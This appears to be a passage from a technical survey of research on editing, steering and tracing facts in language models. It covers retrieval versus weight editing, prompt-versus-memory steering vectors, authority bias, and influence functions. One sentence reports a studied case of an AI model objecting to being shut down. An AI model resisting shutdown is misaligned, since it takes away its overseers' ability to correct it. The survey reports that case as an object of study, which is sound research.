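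The researchers compared these methods with continued fine-tuning using LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA learned new facts well for about the first 100,000 updates, then declined until the model did no better than before, and on some tests worse. The researchers also tried blending the newly trained weights with the earlier ones after each of the eight periods, instead of replacing the earlier ones. This version learned more slowly at first, but overtook plain fine-tuning after about 100,000 updates and forgot little. Training on new facts sometimes improved its answers about older ones.

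Retrieval did best overall. The researchers stored every question with its answer. For each new question, they put the two most similar stored questions and their answers in the prompt. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the original questions, since the system only had to look them up. It was 78.6% on rephrased questions and 66.2% on questions written in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Answering took at most twice as long.

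However, retrieval hardly improved answers to questions that combined two updated facts. One such question might ask which company makes the product that podcasts are named after. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so a search based on its wording may miss the fact that Apple makes the iPod. The system found both facts for only 10% of such questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them. Although retrieval avoids damaging the weights, accuracy on rephrased questions about older facts also fell as the store filled up with similar entries, which made the right fact harder to find.

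### Selective Contextual Reasoning

Ren and colleagues also compared editing with a retrieval method called Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which He, Song and Sun (2025) introduced in *Knowledge Updating?* as an alternative to model editing. SCR stores new facts as ordinary text, so it changes no weights and needs no training. For each question, a search tool finds the most similar facts, and the model itself selects any that are relevant. These are added to the prompt, or if none are relevant, the model answers without them.

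On Llama 3.1 8B with the full zsRE dataset, SCR gave the new answer to 84.4% of the edited questions, compared with 69.5% for AlphaEdit. On questions that depend on the new facts, SCR scored 46.4% and AlphaEdit 8.6%. Many of these questions only use another name for the subject or ask about the same fact in reverse, so one retrieved fact is enough. This would explain the contrast with the poor results for two-step questions on WikiBigEdit.

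In every comparison that Ren and colleagues report, SCR had a higher average over the four usual measures than any weight-editing method, but other methods beat it on some individual measures. After single edits to Qwen3-14B, the model gave the new answer 68.5% of the time with ROME and 49.3% with SCR. WISE sometimes preserved unrelated answers better than SCR, though often because WISE had learned little.

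These results don't independently confirm the earlier claims for SCR. Its three inventors and Futing Wang used it as the baseline in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025), and all four also co-wrote the 2026 paper. The support from Thede and colleagues is more valuable because they are a separate group, used other data and built their own retrieval system.

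Retrieval also can't repair a model that editing has ruined. When Ren and colleagues added SCR to edited models, the one with 10 ROME edits gave the new answer 84% of the time, but the one with 100 scored zero. It could no longer use even an answer placed in its prompt. The model edited with MEMIT scored zero by 500 edits in this test, although the same paper reports 71% at that point without retrieval. Ren and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

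Weight editing's one remaining practical advantage is faster answers. AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds per edit and 0.83 seconds per answer, while SCR needed no editing time but took 1.67 seconds per answer. At these speeds, AlphaEdit saves time overall once users ask more than about 17 questions per edit. SCR also works only if the model follows retrieved text that contradicts what it has memorized.

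### Methods built for many edits

Some combinations of method and model do not collapse after many edits. In *ALOE* (September 2026), Llama 3.1 8B edited with AlphaEdit still gave the new answer to between 98% and 100% of edited questions after 839 to 1,301 edits, and to at least 80% of rephrased ones. But only 33% to 58% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. AlphaEdit also worked on Llama 2 7B, where Ren and colleagues found that it failed completely. ROME had about 98% efficacy on Qwen3-8B, while Ren and colleagues measured almost zero on Qwen3-14B. The two studies used different versions or sizes of these models and scored answers differently, and neither study explains the disagreement.

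Making edits in batches may also help. In the negation tests, MEMIT's edits still worked on most normal prompts after 2,000 batched edits, so a developer with a complete list of corrections may do better than the one-at-a-time results suggest.

Other methods leave the original weights alone. GRACE keeps a list of stored activations, each paired with a replacement. When a new activation is close enough to a stored one, GRACE substitutes the replacement. Otherwise the model runs as before, so answers to unrelated questions almost never change. But a rephrased question usually produces an activation too far from the stored one to trigger the replacement. In Ren and colleagues' full zsRE test on Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE gave the new answer to 60.3% of the edited questions and only 2.7% of the rephrased ones.

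ALOE tries to make this matching more flexible, and builds it into one MLP layer. If W is the layer's frozen second matrix and h is its input, the new output is

Wh + g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + gₙuₙ

Each edit i has a vector uᵢ that carries the new fact and a gate gᵢ between 0 and 1. The gate depends on how well the direction of h matches an "address" learned for that edit, and it is exactly zero when the match is poor. ALOE learns the addresses by training on rephrasings that should open the gate and on questions that should leave it closed, including other questions about the same subject, such as a question about someone's employer when the edit changed their birthplace.

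Across three models and three datasets, ALOE's efficacy was between 0.955 and 0.999 and its locality between 0.981 and 1.000. Its generalisation was only 0.217 to 0.472, so it missed more than half of the rephrased questions. This happened because its gates stayed mostly closed on those questions, opening to an average of 0.057 in a sample of 256 edits, compared with 0.860 on the original questions. ALOE sets a threshold for each gate to keep it closed on unrelated questions. Without this step, generalisation improved slightly but locality fell by 96.5 percentage points, so lowering the thresholds alone would be a poor way to catch more rephrasings.

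ALOE also fits all its edits at once, so these results don't show how well it works when new edits keep arriving. In Llama 3.1 8B, each edit adds 14,336 numbers for its address and 4,096 for its output vector. Storing all of WikiBigEdit would take about 9.3 billion numbers, more than the model has weights.

Deleting ALOE's added vectors restores the original model exactly, so anyone with a copy of the edited model can get the old answers back.

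## Steering a model between its prompt and its memory

Retrieval helps only if the model uses the retrieved text when that text contradicts what it learned in training. Sometimes an operator wants the model to rely on its training instead, for example when a search tool returns a false claim about something the model knows. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations or removes one. It can push the model toward either source, and the operator can switch it off at any time.

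### The conflict test

The standard test gives a model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Lyon", and then asks for the capital of France. If the model answers "Lyon", it followed its prompt, and if it answers "Paris", it used its memory. Researchers then calculate

prompt-following rate = answers that match the false statement / all questions

The test only works for facts that the model knows, so researchers first ask the questions without the false statement. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) built their steering vector in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* using only questions that the model answered correctly in five different wordings. Researchers also count memory answers separately, because some answers match neither source. For example, a method that made the model write nonsense would lower the prompt-following rate without bringing back "Paris".

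Results on this test vary widely between models and between datasets. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single false passage at least 94% of the time. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3 8B gave the passage's answer to 43% of the questions in the NQ-Swap dataset and 69% in Macnoise. Reports of steering results should therefore include the unsteered rate on the same questions.

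### How a steering vector works

The usual recipe is the difference of means that some truth probes also use. Researchers record the activation h at one layer, often at the last token of the prompt, and compute

v = (mean of h when the model answers from memory) − (mean of h when it follows the prompt)

If u is v scaled to length 1, there are three common ways to use it:

- add it: h′ = h + αv
- remove it: h′ = h − (u · h)u
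- set it to a fixed value c: h′ = h + (c − u · h)u

For example, if h = (3, 1) and u = (1, 0), adding 2u gives (5, 1), removing the component along u gives (0, 1), and setting that component to −6 gives (−6, 1). Each edit leaves the rest of the activation, here the second number, unchanged. Researchers who add a vector have to choose its strength α. If α is too small, the answer doesn't change, and if it is too large, the model stops writing sensible text.

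### A one-dimensional knob

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a single direction that controls whether a model answers from its prompt or its memory. Each prompt contained a false passage, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to rely only on it. A model passed a passage-question pair only if it answered correctly under both instructions, so a model that always followed the passage would score zero. After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, Llama 3.1 8B passed 95% of the pairs.

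The researchers then compared runs that differed only in the instruction. Copying the last token's attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 from one run into the other was enough to switch the answer. The passage's answer became likely only after layer 24, which suggests that the model first selects a source and then retrieves the answer from it.

To find the direction u, the researchers adjusted it at layer 16 until swapping only the component along u between two runs made each run give the other's answer. They then deleted the instruction from the prompts and set the component to 6 to get the passage's answer or −6 to get the remembered one. The fine-tuned model passed 83% of the items this way. The same direction also worked in the standard instruction-following version of Llama, which had not been trained on the task. That model passed 73%, far more than with written instructions. The fine-tuning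 therefore seems to have taught the model to use a direction it already had.

In the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, the knob scored zero unless the prompt contained worked examples. It worked better when the passage stated the answer outright. In arithmetic questions, the passage could give a false result for the whole sum or for only one step, such as "5 + 1 = 8", and models were generally worse at using the false step. The knob may therefore control copying from the prompt more than reasoning from it.

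### Steering with sparse features

An ordinary steering vector can disturb other features that overlap with it. Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid this by using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation as a list z of mostly zero entries. Their method, SpARE, first records these lists on conflict questions and groups them by which source the model used. It keeps the few entries that best predict the group, and notes their average strength when the model follows the prompt (z_prompt) and when it answers from memory (z_memory). To push a new answer towards memory, it computes

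z⁻ = min(z, z_prompt) for the entries linked to following the prompt

z⁺ = max(z_memory − z, 0) for the entries linked to memory

h′ = h + α(Dz⁺ − Dz⁻)

where D turns entries back into activations. The limits keep the change small. If a prompt entry usually has strength 2 but is now at 1.5, SpARE subtracts 1.5. If a memory entry usually has strength 3 and is now at 1, SpARE adds 2.

The method adds only this difference to h. In experiments, replacing h with the SAE's reconstruction lost so much information that accuracy fell almost to zero.

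The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the answer it was steered towards. For the middle row, the prompt included examples that showed which source to use.

| Method | NQ-Swap, memory | NQ-Swap, prompt | Macnoise, memory | Macnoise, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 26.6% | 42.7% | 19.0% | 69.4% |
| Examples in the prompt | 43.7% | 73.4% | 29.5% | 51.8% |
| SpARE | 47.5% | 77.7% | 30.7% | 92.2% |

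SpARE did best in every column, but its lead over well-chosen examples was small in three of the four. Even when steered towards memory, the model gave the remembered answer less than half the time, too rarely for an operator who needs to block false documents. The method also has to both remove the unwanted entries and add the wanted ones. With removal alone, the model gave neither answer, and with addition alone, the results were worse than with no steering.

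### Steering with claimed authority

Successfully steering a model along a direction doesn't show that the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, designed an experiment to test these separately. They kept a false claim fixed and changed only how much authority the prompt gave it. One prompt says, "The grass is definitely purple," and its partner presents the same claim as an unverified rumour. The model then completes "The grass is", and the researchers compare its scores for 12 colours.

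They built their direction from prompts in which the claim was true, such as a confident and a doubtful statement that grass is green. Because prompt and memory agree there, the direction can't simply encode which of two conflicting answers the model is about to give. With H for high authority and L for low,

d = (mean of h over H prompts) − (mean of h over L prompts)

In Qwen 2.5 7B, the model followed false claims with low authority 14% of the time. Adding the vector 4d at layer 21 raised this to 76%. The model followed claims with high authority 90% of the time, and subtracting 3d lowered this to 6%. A random vector of the same length had a much smaller effect. Among all 12 colours, the one named in the prompt gained the most from steering in 76% of examples, so the vector wasn't just promoting one particular colour.

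The direction also worked for other signs of authority, such as a credible source, cited evidence or a consensus. First-person confidence was an exception. Replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed Qwen's behaviour by only about one percentage point, and the direction built from that contrast had little effect.

These are strong interventions. A change of 4d is four times the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, so it may push the activations to values they never take in normal use.

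### Swapping natural values

To test what the model does with its own values, Shih and colleagues swapped them between matched prompts. If s is d scaled to length 1, each activation has an authority value z = s · h. Giving the rumour prompt the value from its confident partner means computing

h′_L = h_L + (z_H − z_L)s

and the reverse swap gives the confident prompt the rumour's value. The researchers did this at eight layers in each run. They summarised the result as

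gap closure = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] / (p_H − p_L)

Here p_H and p_L are the prompt-following rates before the swap, p_L←H is the rate for low-authority prompts that received high values, and p_H←L is the rate for the reverse.

Gap closure was 68% in Qwen 2.5 7B, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B, and about zero for random directions. These figures are easy to misread, because the formula adds two swaps but divides by one gap. If the authority values fully explained the difference, each swap would close the whole gap and the score would be 200%. Suppose that the original rates are 0.90 and 0.14. If the swaps changed them to 0.64 and 0.40, then

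gap closure = (0.26 + 0.26) / 0.76 = 68%

although each swap covered only about a third of the distance. The paper's statement that the swaps reproduce 30% to 68% of the shift therefore sounds stronger than it is. On average, one swap reproduced 15% to 34% of it.

The strength of the evidence also differs between models. The researchers compared the authority direction with control directions that match the natural variation in the activations. In the stricter of two such comparisons, its effect was seven times that of the best control in Qwen but only 1.2 times in Llama, and the margin in OLMo was slight. The claim that Qwen uses this direction seems fairly well supported, but in the other two models many directions may work nearly as well.

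Using more directions at each layer moved the answers further. On new colour questions in Qwen, one direction covered 33% of the distance per swap, two covered 69% and four covered 84%. But in all 99 attempts, a pair of directions chosen using shuffled authority labels did at least as well as the real pair. The extra directions affect the answer without being specific to authority.

### What carries over to another task

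Shih and colleagues then asked Qwen what objects are made of, again with claims of high or low authority. Swapping along directions learned from these material questions closed 57% of the gap, while directions learned from colours closed only 9% and the best control closed 4%. In the reverse test, on the colour task, the colour directions closed 74% of the gap and the material directions closed 21%. The two tasks used different prompts to estimate the directions, so the subject matter may not be the only reason for the difference.

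The values themselves transferred much better. When the researchers kept the directions learned from materials but inserted values measured on colour prompts, they closed 68% of the gap. This fell to 8% when they mixed up which values came from high-authority prompts. The average colour value for each authority level worked as well as individual values, so the model apparently needs only a rough "high" or "low" signal along the right direction for the task.

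A further test used facts about states and countries. A direction learned on one set distinguished high from low authority on the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But swapping values along that direction had little effect at any of the 28 layers. The largest effect was 0.014 for transfer one way and 0.038 for the other, compared with original differences between high and low authority of 0.454 and 0.492. As with truth probes, being able to read a feature reliably is little evidence of being able to control it.

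This last test changed one layer at a time, while the colour and material tests changed eight. The researchers leave open whether repeated swaps would have had more effect on states and countries. They also found that the influence of authority depended on wording that should not matter. Adding redundant statements to the prompt, such as one saying that each entity is itself, reduced the differences to 0.120 and 0.065, and irrelevant padding had a similar effect.

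### Evidence for a more general direction

Lou and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about transfer in October 2026. They subtracted the average activation for questions with a conflicting passage from the average for the same questions alone, and added or subtracted the result at one layer. A vector built from NQ-Swap raised the share of memory answers in Llama 3.1 8B on four other datasets, but very unevenly:

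| Dataset | Memory answers, unsteered | Memory answers, steered |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.8% | 83.9% |
| MacNoise | 46.2% | 60.0% |
| MemoTrap | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| CounterFact | 35.7% | 38.9% |

Steering towards the prompt also helped on longer tasks. On RGB, where the model must use retrieved documents that contradict its memory, Llama's score rose from 62% to 82%. Llama gained between 0.4 and 4.7 points on tests of following instructions and remembering long conversations.

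The vector may partly represent the presence of a passage, and not just a choice between sources, because only one of the two sets of prompts used to build it had a passage. Lou and colleagues tested this by building another vector with irrelevant passages. On ParaConflict, the original vector raised memory answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, and the one from irrelevant passages raised them to 74.0%. The second vector therefore produced more than four-fifths of the original's gain without any conflict in the prompts used to build it.

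These results conflict with those of Shih and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Lou and colleagues added a vector at a strength chosen to work well, which can change answers on a new task even if the model makes little use of that direction there. Swapping natural values is a harder test of whether the model uses the direction. The vectors also differ, since one came from adding a passage and the other from changing how authoritative a claim sounds.

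When there was no conflicting passage, steering lowered accuracy on questions that the unsteered model answered perfectly. Steering towards memory lowered it to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset, and steering towards the prompt lowered it to between 86% and 92%. An operator would therefore do better to steer only when a conflict is likely. Zhao and colleagues found that a simple probe on the middle layers can detect such conflicts, although probes have problems with new kinds of text.

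### Copying and recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, compared steering toward the prompt with steering toward memory in three models with 1 or 2 billion weights. They used pairs of contexts that contained the same false answer. One question asked which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on, and the correct answer is Antarctica. One context placed the ridge in the Americas, while the other mentioned the Americas only in an unrelated sentence about heirloom seeds. The steering vector was the average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of context.

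A steering strength of 3 was enough to make the models copy a false answer they would otherwise have ignored. This worked at the subject, the false answer or the last token, and barely affected fluency. Making them recall the true answer took a strength of 30 and worked only at the tokens of the false answer. It also sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is. By the last token, the model was apparently already relying on the context. Steering at the false answer worked because later layers then attended less to it and more to the subject of the question.

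Steering the model towards copying was easier than steering it towards recall in terms of the strength needed, the choice of position and the damage to the text, but not the success rate. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, steering towards recall restored the true answer in up to 66% of cases in Gemma 2 2B, while steering towards copying produced the false answer in up to 34%. All prompts also told the model to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which probably made copying easier to trigger. The researchers say this instruction may have shaped the behaviour they studied.

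Other results on this asymmetry are mixed. Zhao and colleagues also found all methods less effective at steering towards memory. But in Lou and colleagues' main tests, steering towards memory had a larger effect than steering towards the prompt in three of four models. In Gemma 2 9B on NQ-Swap, steering towards memory raised memory answers by 48 points, while steering towards the prompt raised prompt answers by 13. Which direction is easier seems to depend on the model, the prompts and how the model behaves before steering.

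### Directions that ordinary readouts miss

The logit lens turns an activation into scores for words, so it can't show directions that hardly change those scores. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied the 5% of directions that affect the scores least, which they call the dark space. In models with 4,096 numbers per activation, the dark space has about 205 directions.

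They shuffled this part of the activations between token positions in layers 20 to 23, leaving the first token alone. As a control, they shuffled enough directions with a medium effect on word scores to harm ordinary text prediction by the same amount. The table shows how often the model preferred the prompt's answer to its remembered one. The last row instead shows how often it preferred the correct answer to a yes-or-no question about cities, asked without a passage.

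| Model and test | No change | Control | Dark space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B, ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B, facts about cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

In Qwen, the shuffle nearly removed the model's reliance on the passage in NQ-Swap but left its recall of facts almost intact. The effect was much milder in Llama. In a separate test, where the models had to repeat a string of 64 random tokens, shuffling the dark space reduced Qwen's accuracy to almost zero at many layers. These directions therefore seem to help with copying in general.

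Disrupting the dark space made the remembered answer more likely, but a plausible answer found in neither the passage nor the model's memory also became more likely, by almost the same amount. The disruption therefore weakens the model's use of context without steering it towards memory.

Making the dark part larger relative to the rest made both models follow the prompt more, although in Llama the benefit peaked at a small change and then declined. Kuleshova and colleagues also used the size of the dark part to detect claims that a document doesn't support. Combined with a measure of how much MLP layers change the predicted words, it gave AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.77. This method outperformed most of those they compared it with, but it is too unreliable to use alone. When the logit lens is used to check whether a model relied on a document, part of the relevant activity may not appear.

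### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

A false claim can enter the prompt from a search result or from the user. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) tests whether models treat these two cases alike. It uses trivia questions that a model answered correctly and adds a wrong answer, attributed either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. When the wrong answer was attributed to the source, seven of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, changed between 45% and 88% of their correct answers; Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. In most models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it was attributed to the user.

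For the open models, Kumar and Chopra computed one direction from the source notes and another from the user's claims, each relative to the bare question. They then removed each direction and measured the percentage-point change in how often the model accepted the wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
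| Qwen3.5 27B | user | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | user | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | user | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, each direction mainly affected its own kind of claim. In OLMo 3.1, removing the user direction did not change deference to sources, but removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did.

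The separation is surprising because the two directions are almost the same, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.99. At a similarity of 0.95, removing one still leaves 31% of the other's length, since √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the shared part represents that someone has endorsed an answer, while the small remainder represents who did. This is an interpretation, and their tests don't isolate it. But in another experiment, they shifted only the difference between source and user, excluding the shared part and leaving the text unchanged. Shifting source prompts towards "user" removed 55% to 61% of the difference in how much the model trusted the two.

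The method failed in two other models. In OLMo 2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to sources just as much. In Gemma 4, the fitted authority direction registered the endorsement but didn't reliably control the answer.

Removing a broader authority direction reduced the share of sources' wrong answers that Qwen3.5 accepted from 42.7% to 5.2%, but the share for GPT-OSS fell only from 59.9% to 44.0%. Scores on general knowledge and school maths didn't change detectably, though the samples were too small to rule out a loss of several points. More importantly, the researchers didn't check whether the models could still benefit from a correct source, so a company that uses this method to make its chatbot resist false documents might also make it ignore accurate ones.

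### What steering selects

All these methods adjust either the balance between the prompt and memory or the weight that the model gives to a claim of authority. None of them selects among the sources that the model learned from. If steering makes the model ignore a passage about Lyon and answer "Paris", the answer comes from whatever the weights contain.

This limits what an owner like Musk could do with such a vector. If Grok retrieved an article from Rolling Stone, steering towards memory could reduce the article's influence on that answer, but it would do the same to a government report in the same prompt. What Grok had learned from Rolling Stone during training could still shape the reply. An authority direction is no more selective, because it responds to how trustworthy a claim sounds. In these experiments, the words "verified source" were enough to make a claim sound trustworthy, even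 without a real source.

The evidence comes mostly from tests of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on short questions with one clear answer. Real documents often partly agree with a model's memory, and a good answer may need to draw on both.

### Instructions and fine-tuning

Steering requires access to a model's activations. Customers of closed models don't have that access, but they can write instructions instead. Minder and colleagues give the most direct comparison of the options, on Llama 3.1 8B. The fine-tuned model passed 95% of items with written instructions and 83% with the steering knob. Without fine-tuning, the model passed 73% with the knob, which was better than with instructions alone, but it reached about 88% when the instructions included ten worked examples. The knob also depends on training, because the researchers needed a fine-tuned model to find it.

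Fine-tuning also transferred imperfectly, with the model doing slightly worse on questions that needed an extra step of reasoning and much worse on arithmetic. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflict between a passage and a model's own knowledge reduced accuracy even when instructions told the model to use only the passage or when the task required only that knowledge.

Asking a model to verify a passage can make it more likely to accept false claims in that passage. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave five models false passages about events that happened before their training ended. One prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed. Another asked it to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then to answer from the passage or decline. Every model did worse with the second prompt. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer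 in 74.8% of cases, up from 42.7% under the first prompt, and o4-mini in 87.0%, up from 33.9%. A fluent false passage can pass the check, and the model must then answer from the passage instead of its own knowledge. With true passages, the second prompt lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer.

A third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to prefer its own knowledge. Depending on the model, it restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that the request to verify had displaced. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of its level under the original prompt. When a model knows the fact, one well-chosen sentence can therefore restore most of the displaced answers without access to the activations.

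The warning helped much less with events after the end of training. For these events, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers, compared with 82.3% under the original prompt. It had little relevant knowledge to use instead, and steering a model towards its memory would have the same problem.

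## Tracing an answer back to its source

Steering can't single out a document or publisher that a model learned from, so someone who objects to a publisher needs another way to find out whether an answer depends on that publisher's documents. Suppose a chatbot writes that Seattle built the Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair. We could ask which training documents contain this statement, which documents made the model more likely to write it, and which sources the model lists when asked what it relied on. These questions can have different answers. A thousand pages may state the fact even though any ten would have been enough for the model to learn it, and a page that never mentions the tower may have made the statement more likely by linking Seattle with the fair.

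### Searching the training data for matching text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that looks for the exact words of an answer in a model's training data. It works for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes everything it trains them on. For OLMo 2 32B, this is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool processes each answer in five steps:

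1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the stretches whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, which favours long stretches with rare words. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
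5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

The search is fast because the institute has sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and the longest match is always next to the place where the phrase would fall in that order. The first three steps averaged 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics processors.

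OLMo's sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 fair appears word for word in the training data. But the developers warn against treating matches as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. The model may have learned the fact from pages that word it differently, which the search can't find. A matching page may also quote the words to dispute them. When thousands of pages contain a phrase, the user sees only ten of them, chosen at random.

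Matches often cover the wording around an answer rather than the answer itself. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo 2 32B's responses to moral questions and found 86% of the matched tokens in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. Small changes in wording also break matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and found it ineffective on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupts the match.

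A search tool can also be trained to find the right document when the wording differs. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, so the researchers knew which article supported each answer. On questions disguised with jailbreak techniques, their trained ranking model put the right article in its top ten more often than the best ordinary search, by an average of 13.2 percentage points. This method finds the document that best supports an answer, which may not be the one that affected the model most.

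### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how an answer's probability would change if a developer added a document to the training data or removed one. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adapted this idea from classical statistics to models with up to 52 billion weights.

Let L(d) be the model's loss on a document d, which is low when the model predicts the document's tokens well. Let L(q) be its loss on the answer to a question, −log p(answer | question). Suppose that training has found the weights with the lowest average loss over N documents, so the gradient of the average loss is zero there. Giving document d a small extra weight ε moves the lowest point to slightly different weights, where

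H × (change in weights) + ε∇L(d) = 0

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures curvature, or how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from the lowest point. Solving for the change gives

change in weights = −εH⁻¹∇L(d)

One extra copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N. To first order, it lowers the loss on the answer by

(1/N) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

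and removing a copy raises it by the same amount. The product after 1/N is the influence score. The answer's gradient shows which weight changes would affect the answer, and the document's gradient shows which changes the document pushes for. The inverse curvature between them reduces the effect on weights that the rest of the data already holds firmly in place.

For a model with only two weights, suppose that

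∇L(q) = (1, 1), H = [[10, 0], [0, 1]]

and that document A has the gradient (3, 0) and document B has (1, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding them up, without H, gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2. But the curvature is ten times as high for the first weight, so H⁻¹ divides the first entry by 10. A's score falls to 0.3 and B's to 1.1, which makes B the more influential document. With 1,000 training documents, removing B would raise the loss on the answer by 0.0011, which lowers its probability by about 0.1%.

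### What large models require

GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights, so H would have more than 2 quintillion entries. Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. For each weight matrix, it builds the curvature mainly from two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. For the second MLP matrix in a GPT-2 XL block, EK-FAC needs one matrix with 6,400 rows and one with 1,600, instead of one with 10 million. The 6,400-row matrix is essentially the matrix C that ROME uses to protect common keys.

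Other methods compress each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers, or rescale all gradients to the same length so that long documents don't dominate. Most also add a small constant λ to the curvature, a step called damping. Without it, a direction with a curvature of 0.0001 would multiply a document's effect by 10,000.

A more basic problem is that the derivation assumes training reached the single lowest point of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and many sets of weights may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore reinterpret the damped score as an estimate of what would happen if someone trained the finished model on the document while penalising changes to its weights and other outputs. They tested EK-FAC against this standard, not against retraining from scratch.

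### Influential documents often don't state the fact

Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many training documents, so typical answers didn't seem to come from memorising a few. In larger models, the influential texts were related to the answer by theme more than by shared words. For an answer in which an assistant objected to being shut down, the most influential text for the 52-billion-weight model was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer is reluctant to let its crew leave. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts only shared phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing".

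A text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. By this result, a page that says "Paris is the capital of France" would have little influence on how the model completes "The capital of France is". The researchers could search only a fraction of the training data and considered only MLP weights, so they probably missed some influential texts.

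In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the whole training set, about 160 billion tokens, of a model with 8 billion weights. They compared their influence method, TrackStar, with two search tools on 5,415 facts. For each fact, they checked whether any of the top ten passages stated it. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the answer's probability rose.

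| Method | Top ten include a passage stating the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar (influence) | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The passages that most influenced the model often did not state the fact. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose. Some influential passages supported an inference. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Others mentioned only a shared first name. For a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was an irrelevant podcast announcement.

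The extra training step favours TrackStar, since both the step and the method's scores depend on gradients at the end of training. A page from which the model learned a common fact early on may produce almost no gradient by then, because the model already predicts its text with confidence. The test therefore shows which passages could change the finished model, not which ones it learned from.

### Tests with controlled training data

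Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence methods by changing models' training data. They trained one GPT-2-type model on English Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts. They removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If one part was rare enough, they removed its other mentions too. They counted a fact as traceable to the removed sentences if the first model learned it and the second did not.

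Only 261 facts met this condition. Among 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, removing the sentences lowered accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filter may have missed some mentions, and models can guess from related facts. Removing "Warsaw" improved answers to some questions about other capitals, because models were less likely to answer "Warsaw" by mistake. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to remove a publisher's influence, since a model may still give an answer after losing most of the text that states it.

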